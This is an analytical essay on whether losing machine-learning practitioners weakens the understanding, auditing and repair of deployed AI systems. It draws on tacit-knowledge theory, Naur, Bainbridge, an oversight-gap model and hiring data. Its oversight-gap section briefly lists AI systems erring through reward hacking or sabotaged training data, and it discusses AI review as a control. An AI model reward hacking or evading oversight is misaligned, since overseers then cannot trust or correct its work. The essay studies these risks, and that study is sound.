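# Whether losing practitioners makes deployed AI systems harder to understand, audit and repair

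## What the claim says and the terms it needs

The claim is that AI systems already in use become harder to understand, audit and repair if practitioners become fewer or stop practising. Practitioners are the people who build, train, test or operate machine-learning systems and know them from doing so. These systems are programs whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data and only partly from rules a programmer wrote.

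A version of this worry dates to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge reported a concern, in a paper on factory and process automation, that automated systems were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who watched them, and that later operators would lack those skills (quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, 2026). AI now does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). An engineer can therefore lose touch with a system without leaving the company. In *Stack Underflow* (2026), Malouf asks how software engineers are to manage work they are forgetting how to do.

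### The argument as a chain

The argument has four steps: an organisation loses practitioners, their knowledge goes with them, neither documents nor tools replace it, and the organisation's deployed AI systems become harder to understand, audit or repair as a result. All four must hold for the conclusion to follow, and each can fail for its own reasons.

The loss of practitioners may not happen, because hiring could make up for departures or engineers could keep doing enough of the work by hand to stay good at it.

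How much knowledge a team loses when someone leaves depends on how widely the team shares it. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, points out that software development has never required one person to understand a whole system, only enough shared understanding across the team to make changes safely. A departure can therefore remove almost no knowledge, or nearly all of it if only the leaver had it. Engineers use the term "truck factor" for the smallest number of departures that would leave a project without enough knowledge to continue. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months as a reasonable time for the remaining contributors to re-establish understanding after an expert leaves. This figure is a proposed rule rather than a measurement, but it does assume that successors can usually rebuild the lost knowledge.

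Whether the lost knowledge can be replaced is harder to judge. Some of what engineers know is tacit knowledge, which they use but have not written down and in part cannot. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change software over many steps with little human input, are a newer possible replacement. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who could not understand their own agent-written code and handed diagnosis and repair back to the agents, relying on regression tests (checks that old functions still work) to catch mistakes. If that arrangement proves reliable, the claim's argument fails at this step, however much human knowledge has been lost.

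Oversight may be lacking for reasons other than lost knowledge, even when that knowledge is gone for good. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, and the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. They add that a capable organisation may still forgo oversight because of cost or negligence. More practitioners would not help such an organisation much.

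The links are not independent, either. Better coding agents give engineers more reason to stop practising, but also make it more likely that tools can do the engineers' former work. Finding that engineers no longer read code therefore does little, by itself, to support or weaken the conclusion. Practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) report that missing understanding can go unnoticed until a change or an incident requires it, so a year without trouble is weak evidence that no understanding has been lost.

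### Three routes of loss

An employer can lose practitioners because people leave, because newcomers never learn the work, or because people stay but stop doing it. An employer who treats these as one problem will probably choose the wrong remedy.

When people leave, their skill still exists elsewhere. The employer can pay to keep it, hire it back, or have people teach it to colleagues before they leave. Storey recommends deliberate conversations when someone joins or leaves a team, and walkthroughs in which developers explain code they did not write.

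Newcomers who never do the work have a different problem. They fail to learn the skill at all, so they have none to retain or revive. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), which concerns product development, predicts organisations full of sophisticated users of AI output who cannot tell when it is wrong, because AI took over the junior tasks that used to build that judgement. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM) that systems which speed up senior engineers can harm younger workers, who benefit from working with experts. Palazzolo reported in The Information in July 2026 that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, though this is one researcher's preference and not data on hiring.

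Retention bonuses only postpone this second problem. The remedy is to keep giving beginners real work even where a machine does it faster. For scientists in training, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes hands-on experiments and the reproduction of known results. The employer pays for this training now, but the benefit comes years later and may go to a competitor.

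When people stay but hand the work over, the danger is skill decay, the decline of a skill through lack of practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, calls the remedy for skill decay the most straightforward in principle, which is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* uses pilots as the model because they must regularly fly without the autopilot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a small example of how practice declines. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions. OpenAI considers this a bottleneck relieved, and it may well be right, but such sessions presumably also helped people share knowledge of the infrastructure.

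General skill is also different from knowledge of a particular system. An engineer may be excellent at debugging and still not know how a data pipeline works if an agent rewrote it last week. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) separates the decline of individuals' skills from the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, which Storey calls cognitive debt. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) lists the related terms comprehension debt, the gap between what a team knows and what it must know to maintain its code, and epistemic debt, which concerns the ability to explain or repair AI-assisted programs. Practice on other programs will not close a gap in knowledge of a particular system, so someone has to study that system.

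Over a long enough period, the routes merge. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that a company that switches off an AI tool may not regain its old human capacity, even if it expects to, because the skilled staff and their unwritten knowledge may be gone by then.

### What there is to know about a deployed system

A deployed AI system is a model in real use together with its code, data pipelines, serving software and monitoring. What a person can know about the system varies a lot from part to part.

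| Part | What it is | What a person can know |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs that prepare data, define the model, run the training and connect the model to a product | Anyone with access can read every line. The reasons behind a line may exist only in a decision record or in someone's memory |
| Data | The examples used in training, and the material that reaches the model in use | Sources, filters and samples. Nobody reads a large training set from end to end |
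| Training procedure | The objective, the settings, the order of the data, and changes that engineers make during a run | The settings, if someone recorded them. The judgement behind a mid-run change is harder to recover |
| Weights | The numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves | Every number, and how the model behaves on any test that someone runs. Very little about why |
| Serving software | Programs that run the weights on hardware, route requests and return answers | Most of it, as with other software, though some faults appear only on certain machines or under load |
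| Monitoring | Measurements, logs and alarms | What it records. Its blind spots tend to come to light through complaints |

The training procedure depends more on experience than its place in the table suggests. Chan and colleagues note that monitoring a large training run involves heuristics and on-the-fly interventions, and data on how well AI systems can help with it are still limited.

The weights are a special case because even a full staff cannot explain most of what the weights do. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, finds that it is often difficult, "even for developers", to predict how and why general-purpose models behave in certain ways. Bodkin and colleagues allow for this limit in their proposal for testing research teams. Teams would need a deep understanding of a contribution's architecture, its implementation and the process behind it, and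 good familiarity with its findings. They would need only the industry's prevailing understanding of deep learning when it comes to the causes of model behaviour.

The claim is therefore that losing practitioners reduces an understanding that was already partial. The right comparison is between the same system with and without its practitioners, so proponents cannot attribute to the engineers' departure any opacity that existed before they left. Saying that nobody understands neural networks does not settle the matter for sceptics either, since people do understand most of what the table describes.

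### Understanding, auditing and repair

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the three abilities, an insurer runs a model that answers questions about its policies. On Monday its engineers release an update with new weights and a new version of the serving software. By Wednesday the model has started citing clauses that do not apply, in the same confident prose as before.

The cause could be in the data, if a change to the document feed dropped the expiry dates and mixed old policies with current ones. It could be a code fault that cuts off long questions before they reach the model. One type of chip might be doing the new software's arithmetic with too little precision. Or the engineers may have rewarded short answers too heavily in training, so the model now leaves out exceptions. A customer would see much the same thing in all four cases.

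Understanding here means being able to explain how the parts work together and predict what each fault would look like. It doesn't require explaining what any individual weight does. A competent engineer knows that a chip fault appears only on the affected machines, so she sends the same question to two kinds of chip and compares the answers. She also knows that truncation gets worse as questions get longer. She can run the old weights in the new serving software. If the problem disappears, it came from the new weights, so she suspects the data or the training; if it remains, she checks the code and the hardware. To tell bad data from a bad training objective, she checks whether the errors cluster around policies that changed recently.

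It does require her to do the reasoning. Bodkin and colleagues propose an examination in which contributors may use AI assistants to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or generate their answers. This tests unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task without the automation.

An audit is an examination of a system or its developer against stated criteria by people who did not do the work. An auditor at the insurer would ask whether the company tested the update against its own release standard, and whether its account of what went wrong matches the logs. How much the auditor can find out depends on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a lowest level of assurance that typically takes a few weeks and relies on querying the model from outside, with limited non-public information. A more extensive level takes months and adds partial access to the system's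 internals, extensive internal documents and interviews with staff. An audit can therefore need practitioners at both the auditor and the company. If nobody at the insurer can say why the document feed changed, the auditor can record that fact but may be unable to find the reason.

Repair means detecting a fault in a running system, diagnosing it, containing the harm and fixing the cause. These steps do not all require the same knowledge. The insurer can restore Sunday's version without knowing what went wrong, if it kept a working copy and the rest of the system still accepts it. Diagnosing the fault requires the engineer's comparisons. Fixing a fault in the code may take an hour, but fixing one in the weights can take longer because it can mean training the model again.

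The insurer's case has a real counterpart. Between August and early September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models intermittently gave worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced this to three infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected poorer responses more often than it should have. The trouble at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Because Anthropic builds such models itself, the incident is better evidence of how hard diagnosis is with practitioners than of what happens without them.

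### The main positions

Some authors expect supervisors' skills to erode seriously. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that the more an AI agent does, the less its supervisor uses the attention and skill that supervision requires, so the supervisor is least prepared for the rare failures where a person is most needed. Their argument covers anyone who supervises an AI agent, including engineers who maintain AI systems through coding agents. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says more cautiously that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it.

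Others see an ordinary move to a higher level of abstraction. Most programmers stopped writing assembly, the low-level instructions that a processor runs, and Chan and colleagues observe that higher-level languages let them write more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended. They offer this as an analogy for what AI could do for oversight, but also list ways automation could widen the gap. The main question is whether a coding agent is dependable enough for people to use its output without checking it, as a compiler (the program that translates code into those instructions) nearly always is. Sceptics of erosion can also point out that the evidence for it is thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists one contested observational study from medicine, a template from aviation, and some small or correlational findings, against a large contrary record from earlier technologies.

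A third group expects AI tools to take over the checking. They argue that agents leave extensive logs, can be monitored continuously in ways no human employee would accept, and could in time review work better or more cheaply than people, so a shortage of practitioners matters less each year. Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as a useful control, but not as a substitute for human understanding until someone proves it adequate. They also note that the control software is itself code that somebody has to understand.

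## Theories of what engineers know that documents do not hold

Engineers cannot write down everything they know about a system, so when they leave, their successors cannot learn all of it by reading. Several older works, most of them not about AI, explain why. They differ on how much of the knowledge is lost permanently.

### Skills that people cannot put into words

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to say how and may even be wrong about how they do it. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing focal knowing, of what a person attends to, from subsidiary knowing, of what the person relies on while doing so. A batsman, for example, relies on the bat while watching the ball, and he misses the stroke if he looks at the bat instead. People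 can describe what they attend to, but they can describe what they rely on only vaguely, if at all.

His example closest to engineering is medical diagnosis. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but a student has to learn at the bedside how to apply the lists. She learns to recognise a disease as people recognise a face, from many small features at once, without being able to say which ones she relied on. An engineer who senses from a few curves that a training run is going wrong may be doing something similar.

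Polanyi accepts that such knowledge can be partly uncovered. Studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, which helps in training, though the learner still has to find the knack of combining them. Teachers can also pass on what they cannot put into words, because pupils work it out by their own effort. This is what he means when he writes that "we can know things we cannot tell". His argument gives an employer good reason to expect handovers to be slow, but less reason to think they are impossible.

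In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins looked for this kind of knowledge by tracing how seven British laboratories set about building a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with internal reports, and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned by visiting and telephoning a laboratory that already had a working laser, or by taking in someone who had worked on one.

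Collins later gave an example of what the papers left out in a *Physics Today* Q&A. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long and have too much inductance (opposition to a changing current) for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

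Personal contact could spread an expert's mistakes as well as his skill, because the experts did not fully understand the laser either. One had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one group of learners could not manage. But a second British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

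The study also cannot separate what physicists were unable to write from what they chose not to write. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", meaning this as a description of normal practice. A later article did give scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When Collins wrote, an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from that article, but had first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. The distinction matters to employers because a rule against secrecy would not get engineers to write down knowledge they are unaware of having.

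*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) distinguishes five reasons why documents do not hold everything experts know. First, people may conceal what they know or lack the space to print it. Second, an expert may not realise what a learner needs to hear, while the learner does not know what to ask. Third, some things are easy to demonstrate but hard to describe. Fourth, experts have habits whose importance they do not notice. Fifth, they have abilities that nobody can yet explain, such as forming acceptable sentences in their native language. Good documentation deals with the first problem and, if a newcomer tests it, part of the second. For the other three, people need to work side by side.

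His case is a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after someone sets it vibrating. Physicists at Moscow State University had reported extremely long ringing times for about 20 years, and no Western laboratory could match them. A Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, still without success. He returned in the summer of 1999, and the measurement succeeded after another week of work. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present. Missing skill did not explain the whole delay, since one crystal the Russian had left in Glasgow turned out to be worse than he had said. Still, the skill passed from person to person and no longer depended on the physicist who had brought it.

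In both of Collins's studies the learners could visit a living expert. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on nuclear weapons deals with the harder case, in which the experts may disappear. Some of this knowledge may belong to a group more than to any one member, a view that Taber (2013) describes in a review of Collins's later book on the subject. If so, losing one member may do little damage compared with breaking up the team.

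### Naur's theory of a program

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, made a similar argument about software in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He held that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up, which he called a theory, and that the program text and its documents are secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, someone with a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

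In the first of Naur's two opening cases, a group that had written a compiler helped a second group extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group was highly motivated and had the full program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, several of its main proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it useless.

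The second case concerns the repair of a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production, which its producer adapted to each customer. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on the system full time for years, since the design stage. They diagnosed faults from memory and the annotated program text, and could not think of any other document that would help them. The customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into difficulties that the fault-finders resolved easily.

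Naur concludes from these cases that a programmer with a theory of the program can do three things that documents cannot. The insurer's policy assistant described earlier can illustrate them.

- She can explain how the program corresponds to the world. At the insurer, she knows that a certain date field decides whether a policy still applies, and which oddities of the insurance business the program leaves out.
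- She can say why each part is as it is. She may cite a design rule, but she also had to judge that the rule suited this situation.
- She can respond sensibly to a demand for change. If the insurer starts selling policies that customers can suspend, she sees that a suspended policy resembles an expired one in some respects and not in others.

The argument that documents cannot hold all this depends mainly on the last ability, changing a program well, which requires seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur argues that no set of criteria can capture such resemblances, just as none can capture the likeness between faces or tunes, so the rules in a document leave them out.

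Naur's argument for human programmers was stronger in 1985 than it is now. Neural networks recognise faces without anyone writing down the criteria, so knowledge that rules cannot express need not exist only in people. Naur's reasoning does not settle whether coding agents can recognise the resemblances that matter in a large program, so that needs to be tested.

Naur says a program lives while a team that has its theory controls it, and dies when that team dissolves. A dead program can still run and produce useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New members can keep a program alive, but only if they work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student needs a teacher as well as a score.

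Naur calls rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", yet a few lines later he advises teams to attempt revival only in exceptional situations, because it is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original and does not quite fit the program text. He would rather the new team discard the program and solve the problem afresh. Calling revival impossible and allowing it in exceptional situations are consistent if only the *original* theory is impossible to recover. For audit and repair, though, a different theory may be good enough. The insurer's new engineer does not have to think as her predecessor did if she can find out why the assistant cites expired policies and fix it without breaking something else.

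His evidence is also thin. He offers two cases, from his own experience or from people with first-hand contact, and doesn't compare them with programs that changed hands successfully. In the same paper he complains that advocates of programming methods have not run controlled experiments, but he offers none for his own view. The compiler case also partly counts against him, because the second group did get its compiler and programmers were still modifying it a decade later. The case is better evidence of a slow decline in quality, which is a real harm but a smaller one than the death of a program.

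Naur's argument applies to an AI system's code, data pipelines and training decisions, since people chose how those parts would work and had reasons, but not to the weights, because nobody ever had a theory of them in his sense.

### Bainbridge's operators

Polanyi, Collins and Naur write mostly about how knowledge is passed on. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains how people can lose it while still in their jobs. She discusses industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator stands by. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which can be an arbitrary collection. Typically, the operator has to monitor the automation and take over if it goes wrong.

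An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that he no longer practises. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. After a long period of watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Something has usually gone wrong by the time he takes over, so Bainbridge concludes that he then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

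Diagnosis suffers for related reasons. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they acquire the knowledge needed for diagnosis only by acting and seeing the results. They will not retain classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this.

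Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites studies from 1950 in which even motivated people could not keep an effective watch on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer makes decisions faster and using more factors than a person can, the person cannot check them as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

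She suggests remedies, including a short period of manual control in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends training people in general problem-solving strategies. By this reasoning, the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice on the job.

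*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument directly to engineers who supervise AI agents, and some engineers now call the problem the paradox of supervision. Bainbridge's points about memory and practice apply well to engineers who maintain AI systems, but those about timing and steady hands mostly do not, and the emergencies are often milder. Bainbridge says that a plant should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap, and that the difficulty lies with processes that have to keep going, such as an aircraft in flight. She also observes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The insurer can restore Sunday's software and let its engineer investigate for a week.

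Another of her points does apply to deployed software. An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the deviation is too large to control. An AI service that quietly sends failed requests to a backup model could hide a fault in the same way, so its engineers would have less warning as well as less practice.

### The oversight gap

These theories concern what people can do, but an organisation also needs to know how much there is for them to do. Chan and colleagues' model of AI research and development includes both. They define oversight as understanding and controlling a process. Oversight capacity includes the expertise to understand the process and the working time and monitoring tools to control it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and the gap is demand minus the oversight that people actually achieve.

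Suppose 100 changes a week need careful review and a team properly reviews 90 of them, leaving a gap of 10. Coding agents then raise the number needing careful review to 300, and better tools let the team review 200. The team now reviews more than twice as many changes, but the gap has grown to 100, even though nobody has left or forgotten anything. If the agents were reliable enough that only 150 of their changes needed careful review, there would be no gap.

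Chan and colleagues list several ways in which automating AI research could narrow the gap:

- Researchers who no longer write routine code or run routine experiments could spend the time on oversight, although they might spend it on making AI more capable instead.
- Logs, continuous monitoring and AI review tools could make the work easier to check, as those who expect AI to take over the checking argue.
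- More capable AI systems could make fewer errors than people, which would lower demand.

They also list ways in which it could widen:

- People may find the results harder to understand, for instance if they use new mathematics, or may find AI errors harder to spot.
- Companies may employ fewer researchers, leaving less labour for oversight.
- Researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors, or may stop supervising the agents closely.
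- Faster progress may leave people too little time to understand what is happening and decide carefully.
- Decisions about dangerous capabilities may fall to a handful of people whom few others can check.
- AI systems may make more errors than people, whether through lack of ability, sabotaged training data or reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success).
- Agents may produce more experiments, code and decisions than people can review.
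- Each decision may matter more, if a single new model brings a larger jump in capability.

Lost practice is only one item on the second list, and lost staff accounts for perhaps two. The lists give possible effects without estimating their sizes, so nobody can tell the direction of the net effect from them. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring the gap directly by recording how often AI-generated code and analyses turn out to have defects, grouped by how much oversight each received. They rate this among the most laborious of their proposals for companies. The model describes how companies develop AI, but the same subtraction works for a deployed system if the changes to review are updates to its data, code and weights.

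### Which layers engineers can forget

The move away from assembly language decades ago is the best counterexample to the idea that losing hands-on knowledge always weakens control. Few programmers now read assembly, but software still works and programmers still control it. Chan and colleagues qualify their comparison only by noting that compiler bugs, though rare, can cause subtle problems.

Knowledge of compilers and processors never disappeared, because a small number of specialists still understand them and everyone else relies on those specialists. Naur's first case shows the difference between using a compiler and maintaining one. Programmers can use a compiler without knowing its design, but the people who had to modify the one Naur describes needed that knowledge, and the compiler deteriorated as they changed it.

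Collins describes how a difficult craft becomes routine. People can learn what was not obvious through contact with one another, scientists can find an explanation for a habit that works, or a skill can spread until most people in the field have it. Someone can also package the procedure in a device that a user only has to switch on. A compiler is a package of this kind. Programmers can safely ignore what is inside it because it has three properties:

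- It is stable, so what people learned about it last year still holds.
- It has a specification, a statement of what it should do that does not depend on how it does it. When a program misbehaves, a programmer can therefore work out whether she or the compiler is at fault.
- Tests and heavy use have exposed most of its faults, so she will rarely meet a new one.

A coding agent does not yet fit this description well. Alenezi classes a compiler as a tool that helps with a task a person carries out, whereas an agent takes a person's intent, plans the steps itself and returns a result for review. The weak point is the specification. Alenezi describes an experiment in which researchers took beginning students' failed requests for code and replaced the informal words with correct technical terms, which mostly did not help. Requests were more likely to succeed if they contained enough information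 about inputs, outputs and unusual cases. Experienced engineers presumably specify more than beginners, but a request in ordinary language nearly always leaves choices to the agent. Naur would add that many versions of a change can behave correctly now but differ greatly in how easy they are to modify later.

Defenders of abstraction reasonably reply that engineers need not trust the agent as they trust a compiler, because the code it writes stays fixed once written and they can test it. This works only as well as their tests do, so it depends on which parts of a system someone can specify and test. Judging from what each part does, the parts vary greatly in how well they can be specified and tested, and a careful company could improve several of the weaker ones.

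| Part | Is it stable? | Does it have a specification? | Do tests and use expose its faults? | Can most engineers forget how it works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and standard numerical libraries | Mostly, though new chips bring new versions | Yes, apart from details of rounding | Yes, because so many people use them | Yes, if their maintainers do not |
| Product code | It changes with the product | As far as the team writes one | As far as the tests reach | Only behind well-tested interfaces |
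| Serving software | It changes often | Partly: its answers should match those of a simpler reference version | Some faults appear only under load or on certain chips | Not safely |
| Data pipelines | No, because the sources change | Often for the format, rarely for the meaning | Format errors are easy to catch, wrong content is not | No |
| Training procedure | It changes from model to model | For the settings, not for the judgement behind them | Each full run is an expensive test | No |
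| Weights | Yes, until the next update | No | Only on the inputs that someone tries | Nobody knew in detail to begin with |
| Monitoring | It has to change with everything else | For each alarm, but not for faults without one | Often only after an incident | No |

A model's weights are more stable than any compiler, since a company can keep them unchanged indefinitely, and anyone with access can test them as much as they want. But nobody can state the right answer to every question a customer might ask, so a good test result covers only the questions in the test and similar ones. Engineers therefore need to remember how to choose the questions and how to tell when an answer is wrong.

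Serving software looks more like a compiler, and may become even more like one as designs settle. For now, the infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 suggest that engineers still need to know how it works.

Data pipelines are least like a compiler because their correctness depends on the outside world. A test can confirm that every policy in the insurer's feed has an expiry date in the right format, but not that the date still means what it meant last year, now that the sales department renews some policies automatically. The insurer can buy compilers and numerical libraries from people who understand them, but nobody outside the company has ever understood its document feed.

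## Labour statistics: whether practitioners are being lost

The insurer can keep its document feed working as long as someone there understands it, so the argument depends on whether companies are losing such people. Labour statistics show little sign that experienced staff are leaving, but they do show employers hiring fewer beginners for the kinds of work AI can do. Economists disagree about the cause. AI companies also report that AI now writes most of their code, but this evidence is weaker because the figures come from the companies themselves.

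### No regular count of practitioners

US labour statistics have no separate occupation for machine-learning engineers, who are counted among software developers, data scientists and computer research scientists, alongside many people who have never trained a model. AI companies know how many researchers they employ, but no one seems to publish the figures regularly. Chan and colleagues include researcher headcount among the figures companies should start to track, and suggest that outsiders estimate it from public sources. For now, nobody can say with confidence whether the total number of practitioners is rising or falling.

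In the nearest occupations, the work seems to be changing more than the workforce is shrinking. US employment of computer programmers fell by 27.5% between 2023 and 2025, but employment of software developers, a much larger group whose jobs involve more design, fell by only 0.3%, according to IEEE Spectrum figures cited by IntuitionLabs (2026). The starting point also matters, because high-tech industries grew at a historically rapid pace in the early 2020s and have softened over the last three years, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*.

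One small piece of evidence concerns machine-learning researchers in particular. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) examines ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where researchers review one another's papers. Since 2021 the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions, at about four per paper, so the field has not run out of reviewers. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in their judgements. Either an influx of beginners or fatigue among experts would produce this pattern.

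### Fewer beginners

The most detailed evidence on newcomers comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use data from ADP, which runs payroll for other employers, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The data cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could do, and compare how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

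Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the three least exposed. If the exposed jobs had grown like the others, they would now employ 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022. They employ 89, which is 19% fewer. About half of this gap is jobs that disappeared, and the other half is growth that did not happen. The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

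Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find faster growth for experienced workers in occupations that depend more on tacit knowledge, which they estimate mainly from the work experience and on-the-job training a job requires. Employers seem to want people with this knowledge while hiring fewer of the beginners who would acquire it. The finding is only a correlation, but it fits the theories of Polanyi and Collins.

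The 19% covers exposed occupations that include customer service and bookkeeping, so it does not measure machine-learning engineers specifically. The result hardly changes if the economists leave out computer occupations. A slump in technology hiring is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it also means that the study is mostly about people in other occupations. The sample contains few firms with fewer than ten employees, so it probably misses many AI start-ups.

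A comparison with a government survey is more reassuring about using the payroll data for practitioners. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the payroll data, but only 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a difference that could be due to chance. But within professional, information and financial services, where most practitioners presumably work, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points.

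Other figures also show that computing graduates are having difficulty finding work. An Associated Press analysis in The Korea Times' *As coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) found that about 7.1% of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering are out of work. In June, the rate was 5.7% for recent graduates in all subjects and 4.1% for all workers, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures reported in KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The investment firm SignalFire found that the largest technology companies hired 25% fewer new graduates than in 2023, according to Marketplace's *The tough job market for new college grads* (2025).

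Enrolment has started to fall too, though from a very high level. The number of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates tripled over a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024. The Korea Times reports that computing enrolment at four-year institutions began to drop in 2025 and had fallen by 8.4% by spring 2026. There are still too few first jobs for all the computing graduates, which is part of the reason their jobless rate is high. If enrolment keeps falling, employers won't notice until the smaller classes graduate.

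Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, told the Associated Press that employers now want people who can oversee AI tools without blindly accepting their output, a skill more common among experienced workers. She warned that unless hiring changes, companies are "not going to have mid-level career people in a few years". Her association has an interest in graduate hiring because it represents the departments that train computing graduates, but her reasoning does not depend on that interest.

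### AI or remote work

Economists disagree about whether AI caused the fall in hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that much of the evidence used to blame AI may instead reflect the effect of working from home. They use data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

Lambert and Schindler argue that AI and remote work affect largely the same jobs. Software developers rank near the top for both and electricians near the bottom, and across all occupations the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. Tested alone, each predicts the decline well: by 2025, the junior share of new hires is about 5 percentage points lower in occupations that are two standard deviations more exposed. When both are tested together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks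 sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

They also looked at employers' behaviour, since an occupation's exposure measures only what its workers could do from home. Among firms with a similar mix of occupations, those that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. The timing also fits. The economist David Deming (2026) notes in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the junior share of hiring had already fallen about 5 points from its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out.

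Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their result holds when they control for remote work. When they use Lambert and Schindler's own measure of it, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations falls from 18 points to 15. They also repeated the other study's method as closely as they could on the payroll records and still found that AI exposure predicted fewer junior hires, so they suspect that the two studies disagree because their data differ. Their best argument is that young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, not in those where people use it for help. Remote work would not obviously cause that difference.

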